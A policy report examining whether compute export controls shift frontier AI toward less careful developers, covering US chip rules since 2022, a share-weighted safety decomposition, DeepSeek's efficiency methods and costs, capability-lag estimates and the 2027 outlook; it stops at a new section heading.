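# Whether Compute Restrictions Shift Frontier AI Development Toward Less Safety-Conscious Developers

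## What the claim says and how compute restrictions work

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI models, run experiments and serve users. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and a few companies in a few countries make the best ones, so governments can restrict who gets them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to hold back AI development in China. These are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or the remote use of chips to named countries or companies. More recently, people worried about the pace of AI, including some developers, have proposed limits on domestic developers.

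All of these are compute restrictions, and they face a common objection. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time and the developers who build them. When a rule sets one developer back, others make up more of the frontier. If they test less and release sooner, the rule has given less careful developers more control over the most powerful AI. Defenders of restrictions reply that the developers who fall behind are the careless ones, and that the delay gives safety work more time.

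### The argument, link by link

Written out, the objection is a chain of three claims:

- A restriction leaves some developers with less compute than they would otherwise have.
- Those developers fall back, and others take a larger share of the frontier.
- The developers who gain have weaker safety practices than the developers who lose.

Safety practices are what a developer does to find and limit dangers, including testing, safeguards, published risk frameworks, outside evaluation and a willingness to delay a release. The conclusion depends on every step of the argument, and each step can fail independently. For example, a developer that cannot buy chips may rent them in a data centre abroad, improve its algorithmic efficiency (the capability it gets from a given amount of compute), or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). In any of these cases, it may not fall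 behind much.

How the causal chain works depends on which developers a restriction affects. Export controls take compute from America's Chinese rivals, and the developers that gain share are mostly American, so the chain as written holds only if the American developers are the less careful ones. Critics of the controls do not usually argue that. They argue that Chinese companies will learn to do without American chips, so the setback will be temporary, and that the United States will meanwhile have lost its influence over how those companies behave.

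The chain applies directly when a government restricts its own developers. If the US government capped the size of training runs, American developers would slow down and Chinese developers would not. Anyone who thinks the American developers are more careful should then expect frontier development to shift toward less careful ones. A voluntary slowdown has the same problem, even among companies in the same city, because a careful company that waits can lose ground to a careless competitor.

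That reasoning already shapes policy well beyond compute. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that the belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead won by moving fast will last, that regulation slows developers down, and that speed is worth more to national security than oversight. He disputes the first assumption by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

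The figure supports two opposing arguments. If leads vanish within months, then, as Abiri says, it isn't worth sacrificing oversight to extend one. But a thin lead also means that a developer who slows down quickly loses first place, which supports the objection to domestic restrictions. Percentage gaps on a test also shrink as everyone nears the top score, so the number may overstate how fast China caught up. Abiri's doubts about how much regulation slows development weaken the objection more. He points to companies that report faster development under well-designed governance rules. If safety rules barely slow a developer, they shift little frontier development to others. This reasoning doesn't extend to a hard cap on compute, which is meant to slow development.

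### Why compute matters

The length of a training run is roughly the number of operations it needs divided by the combined speed of its chips. One US regulation, the diffusion rule of January 2025, put the frontier at 10^26 operations, about ten times the scale of GPT-4. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, performs around 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 58 days on 50,000 H100s and 19 months on 5,000, by which time frontier runs would be larger.

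Training is the most visible use of compute, but restrictions also limit experiments and safety work. Before committing months of chip time to one large training run, researchers test ideas on many smaller ones, so a developer with few chips can test fewer ideas. Safety work also uses these chips. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means running it many thousands of times, on chips the developer could otherwise use to earn money.

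Developers also need compute for inference, which is running a trained model to serve users. Models that reason at length or work as agents use far more compute per task. In early 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that China still faced "stubborn compute bottlenecks in inference scaling and deployment", even after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had startled the industry with cheap, capable models. A developer that can train a good model but cannot serve it earns less from it and has less to spend on the next one.

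A shortage of chips does not necessarily produce a worse model, because the developer chooses what to cut. It can train a smaller model, run fewer experiments, turn customers away or do less safety testing, and export rules do not determine which.

### The American controls since 2022

The United States can restrict China's compute because it and its allies control chokepoints in the supply chain for advanced chips. Gregory Allen counted four in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules: the chips themselves, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components of those machines. Blocking only the chips would leave China free to build its own, so the rules also cover chip factories. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer written for AI safety readers in early 2025, treats the limits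 on design software and factory equipment as harder for China to get around than the limits on chips, because Chinese firms can rent foreign chips or link together larger numbers of weaker ones.

The main steps are below. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers those up to September 2025. For later steps, this report uses *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department office that writes the rules), and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

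- October 2022: the Commerce Department requires licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- October 2023: a new test of performance density catches chips that Nvidia had redesigned to slip under the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: the controls extend to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need.
- January 2025: the diffusion rule sorts the whole world into three tiers, with caps on chips for the middle tier and China in the lowest.
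- April 2025: the government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, its latest cut-down chip. NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge as a result.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule.
- July and August 2025: the H20 ban ends. Nvidia said in July that the government had promised licences, as Fortune (2025) reported, and approval followed in August on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.
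- January 2026: licence applications for the H200, a stronger chip, move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: a new rule requires licences for chips bound for large data centres, anywhere in the world, that serve Chinese-headquartered companies.

Compute restrictions have not tightened steadily. The AI Diffusion Rule, which had the widest reach, bound almost no one. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Most of the rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

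The early rules restricted China less than their wording suggests. The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the slower chips in China as the A800 and H800 until the October 2023 rules stopped it. The Congressional Research Service adds that new controls take time to prepare and become known before they take effect, which gives Chinese firms a chance to stockpile.

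A fixed limit can also become more restrictive over time. Under the diffusion rule, each middle-tier country could have imported the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027. CSIS calculated that the same processing power would take about 22,000 of Nvidia's next-generation B200s, or 13,000 of the GB300s after those. Because developers without a cap keep adding processing power, an allowance that looked generous in 2025 would have looked meagre two years later.

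The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as reasons for the controls. The government did not cite AI safety, so any shift the controls have caused in frontier AI toward more or less careful developers is a side effect.

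### Putting the shift into numbers

It helps to have a definition of what might get better or worse. Give each developer a share of the frontier, with the shares adding up to one, and a score for its safety practices. Overall safety S is then the average score, weighted by share:

S = sum of (share × practice score)

A restriction can change S by moving shares or by changing scores. Take the new total minus the old one, then add and subtract the sum of new shares times old scores. The change splits exactly in two:

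change in S = sum of (new share − old share) × old score + sum of new share × (new score − old score)

The part calculated using the old scores is the **composition effect**, which comes from developers gaining or losing share of the frontier while their practices stay the same. The remainder is the **behaviour effect**, which comes from developers changing their practices in response to the restriction.

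In an invented example, Developer A scores 2.5 and holds 60% of the frontier, while Developer B scores 1.0 and holds 40%. Export controls on B then raise A's share to 80% and cut B's to 20%.

| | A: share, score | B: share, score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 60%, 2.5 | 40%, 1.0 | 1.90 |
| Shares move | 80%, 2.5 | 20%, 1.0 | 2.20 |
| Practices change as well | 80%, 2.2 | 20%, 0.5 | 1.86 |

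The composition effect is +0.30, so the controls would have made the frontier safer if nothing else had changed. But suppose that B is short of chips and in a hurry, so it cuts its testing and drops to 0.5, while A relaxes to 2.2 because its rival is further behind. The behaviour effect is then −0.34, and the frontier ends up slightly less safe than it began.

With only two developers, the composition effect is the share that moves times the gap between their scores, here 0.2 × 1.5. If the two are about equally careful, even a large shift in share will barely change S. Much of the argument over export controls is therefore about how much more careful American developers are.

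The behaviour effect depends mostly on the leader. A holds 80% of the frontier after the controls, and could cancel the whole gain if its score fell from 2.5 to 2.125. If the scale stops at zero, B could not cancel the gain alone, because its score is 1.0 and would have to fall by 1.5. On these numbers, the conduct of the developers that the controls protect deserves at least as much attention as the conduct of the restricted developers, which critics of export controls tend to focus on.

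If the restriction instead caps A, so that A holds 40% and B holds 60%, S falls to 1.6. A's score would have to rise from 2.5 to 3.25 to bring S back to 1.9. A domestic cap can therefore avoid lowering S, but only if the capped developers become much more careful or B picks up little of what A gives up.

The diffusion rule was meant to contain advanced AI, but it could have encouraged developers to release their models openly. It controlled the export of the trained parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models and exempted any model whose weights were public. CSIS thought this gave middle-tier countries an incentive to turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify and which nobody can recall. The government dropped the rule before it took effect, so this possibility was never tested.

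The formula has limits. The split between the two effects depends on a convention. Pairing the share changes with the new scores instead of the old ones changes the effects in the example to +0.34 and −0.38, with the same total. "Share of the frontier" also has no agreed unit, and counting chips, users or leading models could give different answers. Finally, S doesn't include timing. With the same S, reaching a dangerous capability in 2030 is presumably better than reaching it in 2028, because safety researchers have had two more years. Pacing, the deliberate development of frontier AI more slowly than is possible, is meant to provide that extra time, but S alone doesn't measure this benefit.

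A more serious problem is that the average can rise while the least careful developer gets worse. Suppose that after the controls A stays at 2.5 and B's score halves to 0.5, while S rises from 1.9 to 2.1. The average is a fair guide if the danger is a slow accumulation of small harms, but if one careless release is enough for a catastrophe, the lowest score may matter more than S, provided that the developer with that score can build something dangerous. That depends on its capability lag, the number of months it takes to match a performance level that the leaders have already reached. A developer with poor practices is less of a worry two years behind the leaders than four months behind.

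### What people expected in 2022

Both effects were in dispute within a week of the first controls. On 14 October 2022, Stephen Clare published *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. He asked how the new rules would affect the risk of global catastrophe but did not reach a verdict. He was unsure whether they would slow Chinese AI for years or decades, and thought they might eventually spur a powerful Chinese industry with no ties to the American one. He also saw considerations on both sides about the risk of war. Economies that depend less on each other have less to lose from fighting, but if the danger is greatest when a rising power overtakes the leader, delaying that moment could help.

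One of the bolder commenters, writing as aogara, guessed that the controls would slow Chinese AI by a few years and considered this good because China "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI. But aogara also thought that once China stopped depending on American chips, Washington could no longer use them as leverage to demand safety standards. A delay of a few years is worth a lot if transformative AI is close, but the lost influence matters more if it is decades off. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* reports a similar point from the political scientist Jeff Ding, that unless AI changes society a lot within ten years, the controls merely separate the supply chains, antagonise China and throw away tools for joint governance.

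Another commenter, ofer, questioned the premise, asking what evidence there was that the Chinese government cared less about these risks than the American one, or was worse placed to regulate its companies. Aogara partly conceded the point about governments but still saw a difference between the companies. Aogara described OpenAI and DeepMind as American-based companies that worried openly about existential risk and had invested seriously in safety, and wrote, "I'd rather those companies reach AGI than others who don't care about safety." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) This is the composition effect. Aogara also knew of no major group in China that professed concern about existential risk from AI. Ofer named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had warned against a "malicious AI race" and called for research on the risks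 of superintelligence in principles published in May 2019. A statement of principles is weak evidence of what a company does before it releases a model, but this one showed that people were ranking the two countries on thin evidence.

Others expected the controls to change behaviour. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, thought Beijing would take them as a sign that it was in an arms race, and that there was hardly a better way to make China commit more heavily to its AI plans. A commenter called Sharmake thought the controls were extremely harmful in the short term, though this could change, and "largely noise at best" in the long term. In Sharmake's view, the difference between American and Chinese values matters less than whether anyone can control advanced AI at all. Thomas Kwa replied that the controls affect this too, by reducing the number of players,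 making an American developer more likely to build advanced AI first, and perhaps raising the chance of conflict. Kwa declined to say what the net effect would be, and pointed out that American developers "might be more or less careful" than Chinese ones.

The thread includes most of the considerations that people still argue over, but almost no data. Aogara cited CodeGeeX, a large language model trained on Huawei chips, as a sign that China was already building alternatives. Wei Dai replied with a correction that has held up, pointing out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made those chips and that the new rules would stop it from making more.

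### Compared with what?

Everyone in that thread was making predictions. Four years later, there are outcomes to examine, but claiming that the controls moved the frontier in either direction requires comparing those outcomes with what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe.

Some of the Chinese chipmaking effort that critics blame on the controls would have happened anyway. In 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, China adopted an industrial policy with the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance. Chinese purchases of American chipmaking equipment rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. The controls may still have sped up the effort by giving Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia a reason to buy at home, but only that additional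 progress should be attributed to them. Washington also restricted sales to Huawei during the first Trump administration, so a comparison that begins in October 2022 counts the effects of those earlier measures as part of the baseline.

Timing makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and AI investment then surged worldwide, including in China. A rise in Chinese AI investment at the end of 2022 is therefore equally consistent with the controls provoking China and with Chinese investors reacting to ChatGPT.

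There are three ways to explain a strong Chinese model that appears despite the controls. Compute may matter less than people thought. The developer may have had plenty of compute, because it bought H800s while they were legal or rented chips in another country. Or compute may matter a great deal, and the model would have come sooner and been better without the controls. These explanations lead to opposite policies, and the model's test scores do not show which is right. It helps to know how many chips the developer had, when it got them, and what its own engineers said was holding them back.

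The US government banned H20 chip exports to China in April 2025 and allowed them again by August, but these policy reversals are not clean natural experiments. After the US approved the chip, the Chinese government raised security concerns about it, and by then China had spent three years learning not to count on American chips. Its behavior in the months after the ban therefore does not show what it would have done with free access to them.

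## DeepSeek and the effort to do more with fewer chips

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American one, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many people took R1 as proof that export controls had failed. Some argued that the controls had even helped DeepSeek by forcing it to be efficient. DeepSeek is a good test of both claims because it publishes its models and much of its engineering, including the number and type of chips it used for V3, the model R1 is built on.

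### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, after training it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down for export. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported results comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

V3 saves compute mainly by using only a small part of the model at a time. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores, plus a shared expert that processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5%, on a given token. A dense model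 of the same size would need 18 times as many operations per token, but it would probably also be a better model, so the saving at equal quality is smaller.

If the router picks a few experts too often, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck while other chips sit idle. The usual fix is to penalise uneven routing during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek relies mostly on a gentler correction. It adds a small bias to each expert's score, lowers the bias after any training step in which that expert was overloaded, and raises it when the expert was underloaded. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their output gets.

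The second saving is in memory. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, requires the model to keep a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token, many times over in each layer. In a long conversation this cache can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek stores a compressed version instead. It multiplies the token's internal representation h by a matrix W to get a much shorter vector:

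c = W × h

The model stores c and a small extra vector that records the token's position, then uses other matrices to expand c back into keys and values when it computes attention. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%. The saving helps mostly at inference, because a chip that needs less memory for each user can serve more users.

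V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, and one unusually large number can cause the others that share its scale to lose most of their precision. DeepSeek therefore scales numbers in small groups of 128 values for the model's intermediate results and 128-by-128 blocks for its weights. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests with sums of 4,096 terms. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek's code moves the partial sum to a more precise part of the chip every 128 terms. It also keeps the most sensitive components, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss (the error in predicting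 text) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

The last group of methods deals with moving data between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel between chips. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek made three changes:

- A scheduling method named DualPipe lets chips compute on one batch of data while they send and receive another, which hides nearly all of the communication time.
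- Each token can go to experts in at most four servers. Data moves at 160 gigabytes a second between chips in the same server but at only 50 between servers, so a token crosses the slow network once per server and the faster links pass it on to the right chips. (The 400 gigabytes a second usually quoted for the H800 is a theoretical peak that counts both directions.)
- DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic and wrote custom low-level instructions for them.

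These workarounds have a cost. About 15% of each chip's processing units move data and do no training arithmetic.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
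| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

A rough check suggests that the hours are plausible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold that the US government used to mark the frontier a month later. Spread over the pre-training hours, it comes to 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, about a third of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is an ordinary rate. Most of the saving came from designing a model that needed fewer operations. The check assumes that DeepSeek reported its token count honestly, since outsiders can confirm the model's size from the published weights but not how much text was used to train it.

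The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the 2,048 chips. The 5,000 hours of post-training look especially small because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, whose training is not included in the table.

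In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth around $1 billion. He said he could not be certain that this was true. If it was, the cluster used to train V3 was about 4% of what DeepSeek owned, and much of the rest was available for experiments, which the widely quoted figure for V3's training cost leaves out.

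Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model comparable to V3, at a few tens of millions of dollars. By that measure V3 was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times cheaper, as people who compared $5.6 million with the billions in American AI budgets seemed to think. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares V3's cost with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, but GPT-4 is a less suitable comparison because it came out 21 months before V3 and training costs had fallen for everyone since.

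### R1, V4 and V4.1

R1 added a second stage of training to V3, in which reinforcement learning rewards the model for chains of reasoning that reach good answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach a few months earlier with its o1 model, and R1 performed about as well. Amodei thought R1 was less of an engineering achievement than V3. He argued that because this kind of reinforcement learning was new, every developer was still spending little on it, and going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. A shortage of chips matters least when such small sums bring large gains. He expected this period to end quickly as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

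Two estimates give no sign that DeepSeek fell further behind the best American models between early 2025 and mid-2026. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that its new flagship, V4-Pro, trailed by three to six months on reasoning. These estimates come from rivals using different tests, so they don't show that DeepSeek caught up. Also, DeepSeek could compare itself only with models its competitors had released.

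The same rule of six operations per active parameter per token shows how little compute the V4 models used in pre-training.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

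V4-Flash needed about a quarter fewer training operations than V3, yet in DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beat that of V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Pro used three times as many operations as V3, which was still just under 10^25. These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which may have grown a lot since R1.

DeepSeek made larger savings at inference. When V4-Pro works with a million tokens of text, it needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much attention cache. For a company short of chips, this may matter more than efficient training.

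DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and served both V3 and R1 on them. Since then it has used more and more Huawei chips, mainly for serving. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash, a smaller model DeepSeek released in September 2026, already handles substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample from DeepSeek's own service, the model produced about 138 tokens a second for each stream, which is comfortably fast. The figures do not show what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips, and the same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

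Training on Huawei chips has been harder. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team post-trained the full V4-Pro model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. But post-training is a late and usually much smaller stage, and the team was not DeepSeek's. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, judged that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

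DeepSeek reportedly plans to try full training on Huawei chips with its next generation, V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to industry sources who spoke to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the plan as a step from inference to full training, which implies that DeepSeek did not use Huawei chips for the main training of V4 or V4.1, and presumably used Nvidia chips instead.

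### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) two days after the fall in Nvidia's shares. It argued that American controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers with plenty of chips have less reason to use them well. While Amazon and Meta spent billions on data centres, it said, DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not win by adding chips and looked for better methods. It added that once China can make leading chips of its own, the country will have both the hardware and the efficient algorithms. Part of Brookings' case depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, and it mentioned unproven suggestions that the company had used more compute than it disclosed.

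Amodei, who wanted tighter controls, thought V3 fitted a trend unrelated to them. Every frontier developer regularly finds ways to get the same performance for less money, and he guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute. On these estimates, a developer that only kept up with the trend should have been able to train V3 for an eighth of what those models had cost about a year earlier.

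Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits "a few tens of millions" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this depends on Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020 his own team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 would have been cheaper than the trend predicted if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million. Amodei believed that progress had sped up since 2020, and the older figure leaves out better hardware, so four may be closer to the truth. Still, he runs a competing company and declined to state Sonnet's exact cost.

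There is better evidence that efficiency improves without any shortage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives several examples from before the October 2022 controls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and within two years the American company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Developers have a reason to save compute even when they can buy as much as they like, because they have to pay for it.

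Only a small part of DeepSeek's saving came from adapting to the export controls. DeepSeek had already used its version of the mixture of experts and its compressed attention in V2, and the broader mixture-of-experts idea came from earlier work elsewhere, including at Google. The H100 offers the same 8-bit arithmetic as the H800. Even the communication workarounds were only partly a response to the export controls, which slowed the links inside a server. The 50-gigabyte-per-second network between servers is standard equipment, and an American developer training a similar model on H100s would face that bottleneck too. The slower links inside the server did make some common ways of dividing up a model less efficient, and V3's design adapts by avoiding one of them.

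In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that China's best developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. By his account, 21 months of controls had not yet made Chinese developers more efficient than American ones. Chips were still the constraint more than two years later, when Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs".

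The reported 50,000 chips complicate both sides of the argument, because a company with that many was not very short of chips by the standards of early 2025. Amodei guessed that the largest American developers had two to three times as many, and concluded that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated. He also wrote that the controls were working, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek being barely constrained. He explained that some of the chips had probably arrived before the rules tightened, and that others, the H20s, were still legal. He expected the controls to matter most in 2026 and 2027, when the frontier would require millions of chips, too many to smuggle.

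Outsiders can also easily overrate DeepSeek's efficiency because DeepSeek publishes its efficiency gains. American developers find similar savings but mostly keep them secret, so outsiders have to guess at them.

The controls have clearly changed what DeepSeek's engineers work on. Shan and Patel describe a release on 30 September 2026 in which DeepSeek adapted six of its software libraries to Huawei chips, and they expect the company to run mainly on Huawei's system by 2028 or even 2027. This supports the prediction that controls would push Chinese developers toward domestic hardware, but not the claim that scarcity speeds up their AI progress, since engineers who rewrite software for a new chip could have been improving the model instead. Scarcity probably gave DeepSeek a stronger motive to save compute, but DeepSeek would more likely than not have been further ahead with more chips.

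### Why efficiency does not close the gap

Suppose that Brookings was right and the controls did push DeepSeek into finding better methods. That still wouldn't mean that it could overtake developers with more chips, because they can use better methods too. Pilz and colleagues set out the argument with a simple model. The performance p that a developer can reach depends on its investment in compute, i:

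p = f(i)

The function f combines the price of chips with the efficiency of algorithms, both of which improve over time. An improvement in either has an access effect, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance so that more developers can reach it, and a performance effect, which lets a given budget buy a better model. A follower can therefore reach last year's capabilities for less money, while the leader spends the savings on capabilities that nobody has had before.

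A numerical version shows how large the lag might be. Suppose that performance depends only on effective compute, meaning operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that both developers know the same methods. If the leader has g times as much compute as the follower, efficiency improves e-fold each year and both developers' training compute grows b-fold each year, then:

capability lag in years = ln(g) / ln(e × b)

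Amodei guesses that e is four. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used for the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, which makes b about four as well. With these values, effective compute grows 16-fold a year. A follower with a sixth of the leader's compute is then about 8 months behind, and one with a twelfth is about 11 months behind. Each doubling of the compute gap adds three months.

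The formula helps explain why export controls can look weak. With progress this fast, even a large disadvantage in chips produces a lag of months. Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag but cannot eliminate it as long as g is greater than one. However, if a restriction stops the follower's compute from growing at all, its effective compute rises only fourfold a year, from better methods, and the lag grows by six months every year.

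These numbers are illustrative, and the real lag may be longer or shorter. Leaders may lengthen it by discovering methods that followers don't have. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes its methods, so OpenAI and Google can also use any innovation it developed because chips were scarce. Amodei expected American developers to apply DeepSeek's methods to models costing billions of dollars. The lag can shrink when a task leaves little room for improvement. Once a model reads handwriting almost perfectly, for example, more compute adds little and followers catch up. Followers can also avoid the expense through distillation, or by downloading a leader's published weights or stealing unpublished ones.

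Who reaches a capability first matters for safety, as does how long others take to follow. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, to appear first in the models of whoever spends most on compute, and to spread as costs fall. Before they spread, the leader can warn others and build defences. If a restriction lengthens a less careful follower's lag from 8 months to 11, everyone has three more months to prepare. The restriction delays the follower but does not stop it, and the extra months help only if the leader and governments use them.

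### The outlook for 2027

Until the autumn of 2026, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models appeared to be shrinking. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, though such percentages can overstate how far China has caught up.

The outlook changed within weeks, after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres and American developers got better at preventing distillation. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. Its rival Moonshot, which normally leaves six months between major releases, expected the gap to grow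 to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) added that Tencent had announced a delay to its next model and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028.

The new rule can't have caused all of this. GLM-5.5 was already in trouble when the rule took effect on 19 November, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Companies also have an incentive to blame Washington for delays that have other causes. Z.AI responded as DeepSeek had. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

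Several forecasts from late November suggest that Chinese AI could lag behind American AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a report by the American broadcaster CNBC that the gap could widen through 2027. Tao's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It also quotes the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap "could persist for quite some time", though Xiang thought China could still match or beat the United States at making AI cheap enough for wide use.

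DeepSeek seems to be planning to use more compute. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, citing the American outlet The Information, reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) that the company was training a model with 2 trillion parameters in September and intended to grow to 8 trillion, counting on Chinese chips. If so, DeepSeek is using its efficiency gains to build a bigger model, as Amodei said every developer does.

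*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. If Washington strictly enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and also withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200, the American advantage doubles in 2027, from 6 times to 12. In the lag formula, this doubling produces the three-month increase from 8 months to 11, although total compute is only a rough guide to how much each developer can put into its best model. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

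Rhodium thinks a muddled outcome between the two is most likely. Under strict enforcement, its estimates for 2030 range from 5 to 17 times, and most of the difference comes from how many advanced chips China manages to make itself.

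## Huawei and the replacement of American chips

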